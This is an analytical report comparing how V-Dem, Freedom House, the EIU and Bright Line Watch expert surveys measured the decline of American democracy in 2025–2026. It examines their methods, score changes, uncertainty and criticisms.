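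Immigration enforcement relates more closely to what the indicators measure. Nord and colleagues report at least 32 deaths in immigration custody in 2025 and thousands of legal cases alleging that the deportation campaign violated due process. These findings are relevant to the indicators for access to justice and perhaps torture.

The lower rating for freedom from political killings is harder to match with events. None of the events that Nord and colleagues cite from 2025 clearly meets V-Dem's definition of such a killing. They mention two fatal shootings by immigration officers in Minnesota, but those happened in 2026. Experts may have had other incidents in mind or rated the general climate instead of political killings specifically.

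### Media, universities and protest

The freedom of expression score fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025, its lowest level since the end of the Second World War. It was the only part of the EDI that changed much. Ratings for government censorship, harassment of journalists and the media's willingness to criticise the government worsened fastest.

Several of the events behind this involve the government's own powers. The White House took over choosing which reporters cover the president up close, and the Defense Department required journalists to publish only "authorized" information. Trump also sued *The Wall Street Journal* over its reporting on his ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and *The New York Times* over its coverage of his finances and the 2024 election. These lawsuits are less direct than censorship because newspapers can contest them in court, but being sued by a sitting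 president can still make editors more cautious. Nord and colleagues also list the end of federal funding for public broadcasting, but Congress made that cut, so it is poor evidence of a president acting alone.

White House spokeswoman Olivia Wales told reporters for the Connecticut Public story that Trump was the most transparent and accessible president ever and that his return had saved older media companies from going out of business. Her reply does not address the main complaint, because a president can talk to reporters constantly and still punish the ones he dislikes.

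The administration used federal funding and accreditation to make universities close DEI programmes and restrict pro-Palestinian activity, and it sought changes to admissions, hiring and the handling of protests. Some universities settled to recover their funding. Governments routinely attach conditions to grants, and the administration can defend the DEI conditions by repeating its argument about discrimination. Conditions on what universities teach or whom they hire more clearly concern academic freedom. V-Dem rates academic freedom separately from other kinds of expression, and that rating also fell substantially.

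Freedom of association fell slightly, from 0.94 in 2024 to 0.91, because of a decline in one indicator, the repression of civil society groups. In September 2025 Trump issued a memorandum with the stated aim of "countering domestic terrorism and organized political violence". It directs federal agencies to focus on people and groups with views that it describes as anti-American, anti-Christian or anti-capitalist. Human rights groups fear that the government could use it to criminalise dissent. In October, about 7 million people joined some 2,700 "No Kings" rallies against Trump, so large-scale opposition was still possible.

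The scores for suffrage and elected officials have not changed in over 50 years, and the score for clean elections is still based on ratings of the 2024 election.

### The comparison with Hungary, Serbia, India and Türkiye

Nord and colleagues measured how long other elected leaders took to lower their countries' LDI scores by as much as the American score fell. Viktor Orbán in Hungary took more than four years, Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia took eight, and Narendra Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Türkiye each took about a decade.

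Staffan Lindberg, who edited the Democracy Report, has said in interviews that Trump did the same in only one year. This is a slight overstatement, because the American line on the report's chart starts from 2023 and shows a fall of 0.22 over two years, of which 0.18 came in 2025. Even measured over two years, the American score fell at least twice as fast as Hungary's.

The choice of leaders to compare matters more. The chart shows prominent leaders who weakened democracy slowly and leaves out El Salvador under Nayib Bukele. Elsewhere in their report, Nord and colleagues say that democracy in El Salvador fell so fast from 2019 to 2021 that almost nothing except military coups compares. Adding El Salvador would make the American case look less isolated, although no single year there matched the American fall in 2025.

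The American decline has been fast, but some other countries have fallen further. Hungary has lost 0.45 on the LDI since 2009, about twice the American total, and Serbia and India have each lost 0.31. In 2025 Hungary scored 0.32, Serbia 0.21 and India 0.26, all far below the American 0.57. Brendan Nyhan, another co-director of Bright Line Watch, sees an "authoritarian playbook" in Trump's conduct but told the same reporters that the damage need not be permanent. Much of the American change rests on executive orders, which a later president can revoke, though rebuilding an agency that has lost its staff would take longer.

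### What "back to 1965" means

The American LDI score for 2025 is about the same as the score for 1965, the year the Voting Rights Act banned racial discrimination in voting. Nord and colleagues treat that year as the start of real democracy in the United States.

The United States had similar scores on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) in 1965 and 2025 because strengths in one area offset weaknesses in another. V-Dem explicitly says it is not claiming that the country has returned to the conditions of 1965. The main failing then was the exclusion of Black Americans from voting and from equal legal rights. In 2025, the right to vote scored as high as it had for decades, but freedom of expression and checks on the president scored much lower than before. Someone who cares most about the right to vote would see 2025 as far better than 1965.

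Naming an exact year also implies more precision than the data support. V-Dem's Steering Committee says only that the score is in the range of American scores from the 1960s and 1970s, which better fits the width of the interval.

Comparisons over such long periods are less reliable than comparisons between 2024 and 2025. The average V-Dem expert is 51 years old, so most of them know the America of 1965 only from study. The same problem affects the finding that freedom of expression is at its lowest since the Second World War, which places 2025 below the early 1950s, when Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign against alleged communists cost many people their jobs.

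### The Democracy Report and the release statement

V-Dem published two accounts of the same American scores in March 2026. In the Democracy Report, Nord and colleagues write that American democracy is being "dismantled" at a speed unprecedented in modern history, and that Congress seems to have abdicated its role. A V-Dem Institute press release goes further, describing the decline as much faster than in any other democracy in modern times. That is true only if coups are excluded. Burkina Faso, which had been a democracy, had a larger one-year decline when its army seized power in 2022.

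In its release statement, the Steering Committee called the American falls "considerable one-year drops". It gave the credible intervals and explained why the election scores could not change, but did not mention Trump or any particular event. But it agreed with the report's central finding that these were by far the largest American falls since 1789.

The Democracy Report carries a disclaimer that its authors alone are responsible for its content, and it prints criticism of itself at the back. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, Michael Coppedge, John Gerring, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Jan Teorell, object there to its "inflated language" and its lack of attention to uncertainty. Most of their complaints concern global trends. The report often weights countries by population, so the United States and India drive the results. The unweighted world average on the LDI fell only from 0.374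 to 0.372 in 2025, and the change in score was not statistically significant in 175 of 179 countries.

Their objection that the start and end dates of autocratization episodes are arbitrary in many respects does affect the American findings, because the comparison of speed with Hungary and the others depends on those dates. But they stand by the quality of the data and call the American decline "the big story" of the year. They attribute it mostly to reduced media freedom and to Congress's failure to hold the executive to account, with smaller losses in judicial independence, the rule of law and civil liberties.

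News coverage tends not to distinguish V-Dem's data from the report's language. The Connecticut Public story attributes the conclusions to V-Dem as a whole and mentions that more than 4,000 scholars contributed data, although only about five experts typically rate each question for any one country. The White House did not separate the two either when Wales dismissed the findings as "a ridiculous claim made by an irrelevant, blatantly biased organization". Her accusation is more serious than the principal investigators' criticism, because biased ratings would undermine the Steering Committee's careful statement as much as the Democracy Report.

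## How Freedom House and the EIU score the United States

Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) use neither V-Dem's experts nor its statistical model, so their scores are a partly separate check on its findings. Both recorded an American decline in 2025. The Freedom House score fell from 84 to 81 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the EIU score fell from 7.85 to 7.65 on a scale of 0 to 10. Both declines look small next to V-Dem's drop from 0.75 to 0.57, and each comes from changed answers to about three questions.

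### Freedom House's 25 questions

Freedom House publishes its scores in an annual survey, *Freedom in the World*, which covers 195 countries and 13 territories. Its analysts answer 25 questions about each country and score each answer from 0 to 4, with 4 meaning the most freedom. Ten questions cover political rights, such as whether voters chose the head of government in a fair election, and are worth up to 40 points. The other fifteen cover civil liberties and are worth up to 60.

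Freedom House's staff analysts and outside analysts research each country and propose a score for each question. They defend these scores at regional review meetings, where staff and expert advisers question them until the group settles on a score. The group starts from the previous year's score and normally changes it only in response to an event that year, though it occasionally does so to reflect a slow trend. Freedom House publishes a single score for each question, without a credible interval, so readers cannot tell whether the group was divided. But it does publish written reasons, which V-Dem's experts do not give.

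The two totals decide whether a country counts as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Freedom House sorts each total into one of seven bands and gives the two bands equal weight. The United States has 32 points for political rights and 49 for civil liberties, which puts it in the second-highest band on both, so it counts as Free. It would have to lose at least nine more points to become Partly Free, for example three in political rights and six in civil liberties.

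The country report in Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives the American score on every question. The table shows the total for each group of questions.

| Group | Points available | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral process | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Political pluralism and participation | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Functioning of government | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Freedom of expression and belief | 16 | 14 | 13 |
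| Freedom to associate and organise | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Rule of law | 16 | 11 | 11 |
| Personal autonomy and individual rights | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 84 | 81 |

Some of these points have little to do with democracy as political scientists usually define it. The questions in the last two groups include crime, abortion and economic opportunity, and a country could do badly on all these topics while its elections and courts worked well. These questions affect the level of the American score but not its fall in 2025, which came entirely from questions about government and political speech.

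### The American score since 2005

Freedom House scored the United States 93 out of 100 in 2005, 90 in 2015 and 89 in 2016. The score fell to 86 in 2017 and 83 in 2020, was 84 in 2024, and fell to 81 in 2025. That is the lowest US score since Freedom House began publishing scores on this scale in 2002, according to its press release *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). Of the 88 countries rated Free, only Bulgaria lost as many points in 2025.

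The press release describes the loss of 12 points since 2005 as erosion under both Republican and Democratic administrations. This is accurate, but the score lost nine of those points in the five years when Donald Trump was president. It also fell by three points in 2017 and again in 2020, so by this measure 2025 was no worse than either year.

### The three questions that lost a point

One of the three questions is whether elected leaders determine the government's policies, and its score fell from 3 to 2. Freedom House gives two reasons. The first is gridlock in Congress, which had worsened for years and in 2025 led to a 43-day government shutdown, the longest in American history. The House of Representatives held only 362 votes that year, its second-lowest total since 2001, and at one point its speaker kept it out of session for 54 days. The second is that the president took over decisions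 that belong to Congress. In August he cancelled billions of dollars in foreign aid through a "pocket rescission", in which the president asks Congress to cancel funds so late in the budget year that they expire before it has to act. No president had used one for about 50 years.

Only the second reason clearly concerns executive aggrandizement. Both parties contributed to the shutdown, so part of the lost point reflects only a dysfunctional legislature.

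The score for safeguards against corruption also fell from 3 to 2. The Justice Department cut the career lawyers in its political corruption unit from 36 to two, and Trump removed the heads of two offices that protect whistleblowers and enforce ethics rules. The Trump family reportedly made nearly $1 billion from cryptocurrency ventures in 2025. In May, an investment firm controlled by the United Arab Emirates agreed to make a $2 billion transaction in a digital currency from a company the Trump family had co-founded. Weeks later, the administration scrapped a rule limiting sales of advanced computer chips used for AI and agreed to give the Emirates access to them.

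Freedom House treats this as a conflict of interest but does not show that the first deal led to the second. The staff cuts better support the lower score because the question is about safeguards, and a unit with two career lawyers can investigate very little, whether or not anyone has taken a bribe.

The United States lost the third point on freedom to express political views without fear of surveillance or retribution, where its score fell from 4 to 3. The government reportedly revoked hundreds of visas after it stepped up checks on immigrants' social media. Some of those affected had only commented on the war in Gaza or the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. A federal court ruled in September 2025 that the administration had unfairly targeted noncitizens for their speech, and the government said it would appeal. Freedom House also cites a rise over several years in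 threats and reprisals for political speech, including some by private individuals.

For two of the three questions, the reasons include trends that began before Trump's second term. Because each question has only five possible scores, conditions can worsen for years before the analysts deduct a point, and the whole decline then appears in the year they deduct it.

The same coarseness hides changes elsewhere, and the three lost points leave out most of the problems that Freedom House describes. The score for free and independent media stayed at 3 in 2025, although recorded assaults on journalists more than doubled to 188 and the head of the federal broadcasting regulator threatened companies' licences. The scores for academic freedom, judicial independence and due process also stayed at 3, although Freedom House describes at length the government pressure on universities, judges and law firms.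 The score for electoral laws stayed at 3 too, in a year when Texas, Missouri and North Carolina redrew their congressional districts to gain about seven Republican seats and California redrew its own to gain five Democratic ones.

The United States still received full marks on nine questions, including those on the fairness of the last national elections, the opposition's chances of winning power, freedom of assembly and the freedom of non-governmental organisations.

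### The US Democracy Tracker

In November 2026, Freedom House launched a quarterly review of American democracy with the Charles F. Kettering Foundation, a research foundation in Ohio. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) has eight categories covering elections, political competition, accountability, the media, belief, education and speech, organisation and assembly, access to justice, and personal liberty. Freedom House rates each category "stable", "under pressure" or "serious concern".

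The first issue covers July 1 to October 16, 2026. It lists one category as stable, five as under pressure, and two (government accountability and media freedom) as of serious concern. Freedom House cites corruption, a lack of transparency and attacks on journalists. Elections are among the five categories under pressure, but that status does not cover the November 3 midterms, which were held more than two weeks after the period ended.

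The tracker is more current than any of the annual indices, but it cannot yet show a trend because it has no earlier issue for comparison and Freedom House does not convert the statuses into points. The media's place in the worst category might mean that conditions deteriorated in 2026, or only that the media already had serious problems that a score of 3 out of 4 did not reflect.

### Government funding and America's allies

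Critics have long objected that an organisation funded mostly by US government grants should not grade the United States and its rivals. Freedom House replies that foundations, individuals and corporations pay for *Freedom in the World*, with no government money. This answers only part of the objection, because the managers responsible for the survey also had reason to care about the grants the organisation depended on.

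The American scores are better evidence of whether the grants influenced Freedom House. The US score fell by six points between 2016 and 2020, while the organisation was receiving grants, which suggests that the money did not buy favourable treatment. There is also little sign that Freedom House marked the country down for the loss of its funding in the foreign-aid cuts of 2025, since the score fell no more that year than it had in either 2017 or 2020, when the organisation still received grants.

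A related criticism is that Freedom House is lenient towards America's allies. In a 2016 study, the political scientist Nils Steiner compared Freedom House's ratings with those of other democracy indices to see whether countries with closer ties to the United States did better with Freedom House than with the others. He found strong evidence that they did during the Cold War, and weaker and less consistent evidence for later years. Kenneth Bollen and Pamela Paxton had earlier studied the ratings from 1972 to 1988, when a single researcher, Raymond Gastil, produced most of them. They found that his errors varied systematically with the kind of country he was rating. Freedom House now uses a team of analysts and review meetings instead.

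Such studies can show that indices disagree systematically but cannot fully establish which one is wrong. American allies may really have had more of the freedoms that Freedom House counts and other indices leave out. Any remaining leniency would matter most for comparisons between countries, because most of the democracies developing advanced AI are American allies. It could not easily explain a falling American score, since a constant bonus would raise every year's score equally.

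### The EIU's 60 questions

The EIU uses more questions than Freedom House, with fewer possible scores for each. The Economist Intelligence Unit's *Democracy Index 2016* lists all 60 questions and their scoring rules. Most answers earn 1, 0.5 or 0 points, and some questions allow only 1 or 0. Axios' *Global democracy score hits historic low* (2025) reports that the 2024 edition also used 60 indicators, in the same five categories.

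The EIU adds up the points in each category, converts the total to a scale of 0 to 10 and averages the five results. It also deducts up to one point from a category if a country falls short on any of a few essentials, such as fair elections and voters' safety. It classes countries that score 8 or more as "full democracies", from 6 up to 8 as "flawed democracies", from 4 up to 6 as "hybrid regimes", and below 4 as "authoritarian".

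Each category counts for a fifth of the index, however many questions it contains. Political culture has only eight questions, so a full point on one of them moves a country's overall score by 0.25. A full point on one of the 17 civil liberties questions, such as whether the state uses torture, moves it by only 0.12. The Economist Intelligence Unit does not defend this difference, which seems to be a side effect of how it grouped the questions.

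The EIU's analysts answer most of the questions, but many answers on political participation and political culture, and a few in other categories, come from opinion surveys. The main survey is the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. A country gets 1 point, for example, if more than 40% of people have confidence in their government, 0.5 if 25% to 40% do, and 0 if fewer do. If a country has no survey, the EIU uses results from similar countries and its analysts' judgement.

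The EIU's use of surveys reflects a broad idea of democracy, in which citizens' attitudes count as well as their rights. The surveys make the index less dependent on experts, and V-Dem and Freedom House have no close equivalent. But using surveys also allows a country to lose points because its people have become disillusioned, even if no institution has changed.

The EIU's questions also favour some constitutions over others. One is whether the legislature is clearly supreme over the other branches of government, which the EIU justifies on the grounds that countries with dominant legislatures tend to be more democratic. The American constitution deliberately makes the branches equal, so the United States could hardly earn that point under any president.

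### The downgrade of 2016

The Economist Intelligence Unit's score for the United States fell from 8.05 in 2015 to 7.98 in 2016, and the country became a "flawed democracy". The EIU attributed the fall to a long decline in public trust, not to Trump's election that November, and thought the score would have dropped below 8 even without an election that year.

The EIU's evidence came mostly from polls. In 1958, 73% of Americans said they trusted the federal government always or most of the time; by 2015, 19% did. The EIU linked the decline to the Vietnam War, the Watergate scandal, the wars in Iraq, the financial crisis of 2008–09 and repeated government shutdowns, and also blamed income inequality. In this account, Trump benefited from distrust that already existed. He had not yet taken office, so his presidency could not have affected the score.

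The explanation is convincing about Trump but does not make clear why the downgrade came in 2016. In every national poll since July 2007, fewer than three in ten Americans had said they trusted the government. If the score had followed trust closely, the downgrade could have come years earlier. Losing half a point on one of the 14 questions about the functioning of government would lower the overall score by 0.07, which matches the actual fall. The EIU therefore most likely changed a single answer in 2016, perhaps because new survey results had crossed one of its cut-offs.

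The United States' new label depended on whether its score was rounded. According to the appendix to the 2016 edition, the EIU assigns categories using scores rounded to one decimal place. This would have turned 7.98 into 8.0 and kept the United States a full democracy. In the main text, however, the EIU applies a threshold of 8.00 to the unrounded score.

Falling trust still matters, since people who distrust their institutions may not defend them. But Bermeo's definition of backsliding requires some action by the state, and the EIU did not point to one. The 2016 downgrade is therefore poor evidence of democratic erosion, although people often cite it as the moment when American democracy began to fail.

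### The EIU's American scores from 2006 to 2025

The EIU gave the United States 8.22 in its first index, for 2006. According to a table in Wikipedia's *Democracy Index*, the score was 8.11 from 2011 to 2014 and 7.92 in 2020. It fell by 0.24, to 7.98, in the decade before Trump took office and by only 0.06 during his first term. It fell by another 0.07 under Joe Biden and by 0.20 in 2025, the largest one-year fall in the series.

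The category scores show larger changes. The 2024 scores come from the Economist Intelligence Unit's *Democracy Index 2024* (2025). *Democracy Index 2025* gives 2025 American scores for only two categories, the functioning of government and civil liberties. The table uses the 2024 scores for the other three, on the assumption that they did not change, and this reproduces the published 2025 total of 7.65.

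| Category | Questions | 2016 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral process and pluralism | 12 | 9.17 | 9.17 | 9.17 |
| Functioning of government | 14 | 7.14 | 6.43 | 5.71 |
| Political participation | 9 | 7.22 | 8.89 | 8.89 |
| Political culture | 8 | 8.13 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Civil liberties | 17 | 8.24 | 8.53 | 8.24 |
| Overall score | 60 | 7.98 | 7.85 | 7.65 |
| World rank | – | 21st | 28th | 34th |

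Between 2016 and 2024, the overall score hardly moved because two large changes nearly cancelled out. Political culture fell by 1.88, while political participation rose by 1.67. The EIU ranks the American decline in political culture between 2011 and 2025 as the seventh largest in the world. It blames polarisation, which has spread from elections and race to subjects such as climate policy and reproductive health. Turnout in the last two presidential elections was the highest in more than a century. If more people vote partly because they fear or dislike the other side, polarisation lowers one category and raises another, so the average understates its effect.

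### What changed in 2025

The EIU changed few of its answers for 2025. The score for functioning of government fell from 6.43 to 5.71, which corresponds to a drop from 9 points out of 14 to 8. Civil liberties fell from 14.5 points out of 17 to 14. The whole decline of 0.20 in the overall score therefore comes from a net loss of one and a half points across 60 questions.

The EIU attributes the lower score for the functioning of government to less transparency and a less effective civil service. The index has a question on each, so the score for each question probably fell by half a point. The EIU's main example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting initiative that Elon Musk led for its first months. DOGE cut staff and programmes with almost no public debate, and the administration had to reverse some of the cuts. The EIU also mentions the dismissal of experienced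 staff at the FBI and the Justice Department, and the resignation of prosecutors who refused to bring cases they considered improper.

Some of what the EIU criticises, including careless staff cuts and constantly changing explanations of policy, is closer to bad policy than to erosion. Dismissals and resignations in law enforcement are more relevant to democracy because they make it easier for a president to use prosecutors against his opponents. The index gives no way to separate bad policy from erosion.

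On civil liberties, the EIU lists the use of troops in domestic law enforcement, failures to respect legal rights during deportations, criminal cases against Trump's opponents, the pardons for the Capitol attack and pressure on the media. Together, these lowered the US score by half a point on one question, or by a similarly small net amount. The EIU's description of 2025 is much more severe than its numbers. It credits the courts with limiting the damage and expects the United States to remain a flawed democracy even if the situation worsens considerably. The overall score would have to fall by another 1.65 points for the country to be classed as a hybrid regime.

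The drop from 28th to 34th place looks more dramatic than the change in score because many countries have similar scores at this level of the table. A score of 7.65 would have put the United States 33rd in 2024, so its own decline accounts for five of the six places it lost, and changes in other countries' scores account for the sixth.

### Anonymous analysts and unpublished answers

The most common criticism of the EIU is that outsiders cannot check its work. It does not disclose who scored each country, how many people were involved or how they resolved disagreements. It publishes the category scores but not the answers to the 60 questions. Outsiders can calculate the size of a change, as above, but cannot see which answers produced it, so they cannot confirm that the 2016 downgrade came from a question about trust. The 2016 edition included a methodology and a full table of country scores,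 but the contents page of the 2025 edition lists neither.

The EIU's best reply is that its questions offer two or three clearly described answers, which it believes makes different people more likely to choose the same one. It argues that a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 7 invites arbitrary scores. The survey questions also have fixed cut-offs, and anyone with access to the survey data can look up the results.

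This is a reasonable defence against careless or inconsistent scoring, but it does not rule out a bias that all the analysts share. Many answers still depend on judgement, such as whether flaws in checks and balances are "serious". Freedom House's analysts make similar judgements, but a reader who disagrees with one can find the question, read the reasons and recalculate the total. EIU readers have to trust the company. Its main safeguard is commercial, because customers would have little use for a risk assessment that was consistently wrong about the United States.

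## How political scientists rate American democracy in Bright Line Watch surveys

Political scientists gave American democracy an average rating of 60 out of 100 in July 2026, seven points lower than in November 2024. The figure comes from *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), Bright Line Watch's report on its 29th expert survey. Bright Line Watch asks each expert directly for an overall rating, unlike V-Dem, Freedom House and the EIU.

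### One number from several hundred people

Since 2017, usually several times a year, Bright Line Watch has asked experts and the public to rate American democracy from 0 (least democratic) to 100 (most democratic). The July 2026 survey had 568 experts, all political scientists at American institutions listed in the programme of their professional association's 2024 conference. They come from many subfields, so a scholar of political philosophy may count as much as a specialist on Congress. The polling firm YouGov surveys 2,750 Americans at about the same time and weights their answers to match the adult population.

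Bright Line Watch has no equivalent of V-Dem's written levels or its adjustment for strict experts, so two experts with the same view of American democracy may rate it differently, for example at 60 and 75. In a large group, strict and lenient ratings partly cancel out. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 568 ratings has a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 points. A change between two surveys with 568 ratings each would have to exceed about 2.3 points to be distinguishable from chance.

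The margin of error does not account for who chooses to respond. In early 2026, 7.5% of the 8,718 political scientists invited responded, according to Bright Line Watch's *Erosion of the rule of law in Trump’s second term* (2026). People who worry about democracy may be more willing to fill in a survey about it. That would lower every rating, but it would exaggerate the decline only if worried experts became more likely to respond after Donald Trump returned to office. Bright Line Watch cannot easily check this because, to protect anonymity, it does not track who responds or collect demographic details.

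Without a fixed definition of democracy, experts can count whatever they consider relevant, including things that V-Dem's formulas leave out. In return, Bright Line Watch gets results within weeks, and the size of a decline does not depend on whether component scores are added or multiplied.

Bright Line Watch separately asks whether the United States meets specific democratic principles and how important each one is. It does not use these answers to calculate the overall rating, but they help explain it. *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) lists 35 principles, and expert views of only two changed significantly between September 2025 and early 2026. The share of experts who thought the judiciary effectively limits the executive rose from 18% to 32%, and the share who thought politicians do not use the military for political ends rose from 20% to 45%.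 Between the surveys, the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's tariffs, and he withdrew the National Guard from several cities. The experts seem to have responded to particular events, since a general improvement in mood would probably have raised their ratings on more than two principles.

### The fall in early 2025 and the partial recovery

| Survey | Average expert rating |
|---|---|
| October 2020 (lowest of Trump's first term) | 61 |
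| November 2021 (lowest under Joe Biden) | 66 |
| November 2024 | 67 |
| February 2025 | 55 |
| April 2025 | 53 |
| September 2025 | 54 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | 58 |
| February to March 2026 | 57 |
| July 2026 | 60 |

Political scientists' rating of American democracy fell by 12 points between November 2024 and February 2025, a few weeks after Trump returned to office. It reached its lowest point in April. V-Dem publishes one score a year, so its data cannot show that experts saw most of the decline by the spring of 2025.

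Ratings then stayed flat through the summer, although Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025) describes a large expansion of immigration enforcement, troops in Los Angeles and Washington, and a Republican redrawing of congressional districts in Texas. The experts may have already lowered their ratings in April because they expected such actions, or they may have thought that resistance elsewhere made up for them, and a single rating cannot distinguish between these explanations.

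Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025) reports that Brendan Nyhan of Bright Line Watch saw no evidence of a rebound in the September survey of 703 political scientists and thought ratings could fall further. Ratings had risen by the next survey, and Bright Line Watch suggests that the November 2025 elections may explain the rise, because Republican defeats showed that the opposition could still compete and win.

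The next survey ran from December 22 to January 7 and came close to being a natural experiment. On January 3, American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, without approval from Congress. Experts who answered before the raid gave an average rating of 60, and those who answered afterwards gave 56. Bright Line Watch worried that its results were already out of date, so it ran another survey in February and March, which produced a rating of 57.

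The raid is a plausible cause of the drop, since it showed a president using force without Congress. But the experts rated it as a less serious threat to democracy than many other recent events, which makes a four-point effect surprising. The two groups also contained different people, and early respondents may differ from those who answer after New Year. On January 6 the government sent up to 2,000 more federal personnel to Minnesota for an immigration operation, though this could have affected only the last answers.

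By July 2026 the rating was back at 60, which Bright Line Watch describes as statistically equivalent to the lowest rating of Trump's first term. It was still below every rating from the Biden years. Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus expected it to fall to 51 by the end of the year.

Bright Line Watch surveyed another 492 political scientists from October 3 to 17. In its summary, Bright Line Watch (2026) writes that ratings "stabilized and then partially rebounded in late 2025 and 2026". This suggests no new collapse before the midterm elections, but the experts answered more than two weeks before election day, so their ratings cannot reflect how the vote went.

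### Poland, Mexico and Canada as yardsticks

The experts rated the United States at 60, level with Mexico and far below Canada (88) and the United Kingdom (83), the two countries that Americans have usually regarded as its peers. Poland was rated at 63 and Israel at 49. The foreign ratings come from an earlier survey, in the spring of 2025, and many of the experts probably know much less about Poland or Mexico than about their own country. The figures are therefore better read as a guide to how American political scientists use the scale than as a ranking.

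Bright Line Watch has also asked experts to rate imaginary countries, much as V-Dem does with its anchoring vignettes. The experts gave 93 to a strong democracy where campaigns compete on equal terms, courts regularly strike down executive actions, and prosecutors work independently. They gave 47 to an illiberal democracy where the opposition has less access to the media, courts rarely overrule the executive, and politicians can influence prosecutors.

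The American rating is closer to the illiberal democracy's 47 than to the strong democracy's 93, as Bright Line Watch stresses, but this was probably also true before Trump's second term. The experts have never rated the United States above the midpoint of 70 since the surveys began, and their rating of 67 in November 2024 was already slightly closer to the illiberal country's. That rating was about 43% of the way from the illiberal democracy's rating to the strong one's, and the figure has since fallen to about 28%.

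### Free elections or tilted ones

In July 2026 Bright Line Watch also asked people to choose the description that best fitted the American political system.

| Description | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Free and fair elections, strong checks on power | 3% | 16% |
| Free and fair elections, only moderate checks | 55% | 36% |
| Unfair, tilted elections, weak checks | 41% | 34% |
| Leaders whom voters cannot remove, no real checks | 1% | 14% |

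Two in five political scientists chose the description that Bright Line Watch links to competitive authoritarianism, a system in which elections continue but favour the governing party and institutions do little to restrain it. V-Dem still classed the United States as an electoral democracy at the end of 2025.

But the question combines two issues, so none of the descriptions fits someone who thinks American elections are fair but checks on the president are weak. This view is not unusual and is close to the pattern in V-Dem's scores for 2025. Someone who holds it has to overstate either the strength of the checks or the unfairness of the elections, so the 41% may include experts who object mainly to the weakness of Congress.

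Judging by their other answers, experts who consider elections tilted probably have the drawing of districts in mind much more than the counting of votes. For the 2026 congressional elections, 94% of all the experts were confident that votes in their own state would be counted as voters intended, and 82% were confident about the national count. Most (81%) also thought that American elections are free of pervasive fraud. But only 60% thought that all adults have an equal opportunity to vote, and only 4% thought that district boundaries do not systematically favour a party.

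District boundaries favoured one party or another long before the redrawing that began in 2025. Experts overwhelmingly disapprove of redrawing districts outside the usual ten-year cycle to benefit one party.

### The public and its partisan gap

The public rated American democracy at 52 in July 2026, eight points below the experts. Public ratings had stayed between 52 and 58 during Trump's first term and Biden's presidency, then fell to 49 in April 2025, the same month that expert ratings reached their low. The public's drop was much smaller than the experts'.

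In early 2026, the public gave American democracy a lower rating than the experts did, 52 compared with 57, but placed it relatively closer to a strong democracy. The public uses the scale differently, and it gave the imaginary strong democracy only 73 and the illiberal one 39. Its rating of the United States was therefore about 38% of the way from the illiberal to the strong democracy. The experts' rating was only about 22% of the way between their own ratings of the two.

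The public average also hides a deep partisan divide. Since 2017, supporters of each party have usually rated democracy higher when their own party holds the White House. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans are not confident in election integrity* reports that after the 2020 election, Republicans' ratings fell from around 60 to below 50, while Democrats' rose from around 50 to above 60. Experts' ratings moved less than those of either party's supporters, but the article's claim that they "didn't budge" is an overstatement, because every expert rating under Biden was at least five points higher than the one from October 2020.

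In February and March 2026, Republicans rated American democracy 64 on average and Democrats rated it 45, the widest gap Bright Line Watch had recorded. By July the averages were 59 and 50. Using unrounded figures, the group puts the gap at 18 points in early 2026 and about 8 in July. The July gap was the smallest of Trump's second term and typical of his first.

The gap between the parties' ratings narrowed, but the two sides still disagreed about what is wrong. In July, 25% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats said elections are free of pervasive fraud. The Republican share was down from 50% in February 2025. Trump had continued to claim without evidence that fraud is widespread. Bright Line Watch also suggests that both sides had noticed Democrats' growing chance of winning back Congress, which could have raised Democrats' confidence in the system and lowered Republicans'. A fall in the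 Republican rating may therefore partly reflect a false belief about elections, and the unchanged public average of 52 is weak evidence of whether institutions got better or worse.

### Ratings from memory

In the same survey, Bright Line Watch asked people to rate American democracy in past years and compared their answers with the ratings other members of their party had given at the time. Democrats rated democracy during Trump's first term higher in hindsight, giving 2017 a 63 compared with 56 at the time, and 2020 a 60 compared with 52. They rated 2024 lower in hindsight, at 52 compared with 62. As a result, Democrats see almost no decline from 2024 to 2026 when looking back, although the ratings they gave at the time fell sharply.

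Republicans' memories were closer to their original ratings, but Republicans too seem to judge a year by how its election ended. In hindsight, they rated 2020, when Trump lost, lower than they had at the time, and 2024, when he won, higher.

These averages come from different samples, so they do not show that any individual changed their mind. But if Bright Line Watch had started in 2026 and asked about the past decade, its Democratic respondents would have described it very differently from those surveyed at the time. A series of ratings collected at the time is therefore more reliable than a single survey that asks people to look back.

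### Judges, lawyers and law professors on the rule of law

Memory is also a problem in a survey that Bright Line Watch ran with the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), from February 19 to March 6, 2026. It asked legal experts to rate, from 0 to 100, the rule of law in the United States in 2026 and, from memory, in five earlier years going back to 2015. They rated 2026 lowest. Bright Line Watch found that their ratings of past years closely follow those that political scientists gave at the time, which is some evidence that hindsight did not create the decline.

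Getting legal experts to respond was much harder than getting them to criticise.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 1,435 | 21 | 1.5% |
| Elite lawyers | 6,466 | 113 | 1.7% |
| Law professors | 4,253 | 193 | 4.5% |

The judges hold life appointments, and two-thirds have senior status, a form of semi-retirement. Presidents of each party nominated many of them. The lawyers came mostly from professional bodies such as the American Bar Association, and the professors from about 50 top-ranked law schools. Bright Line Watch warns that the groups may not be representative of their professions.

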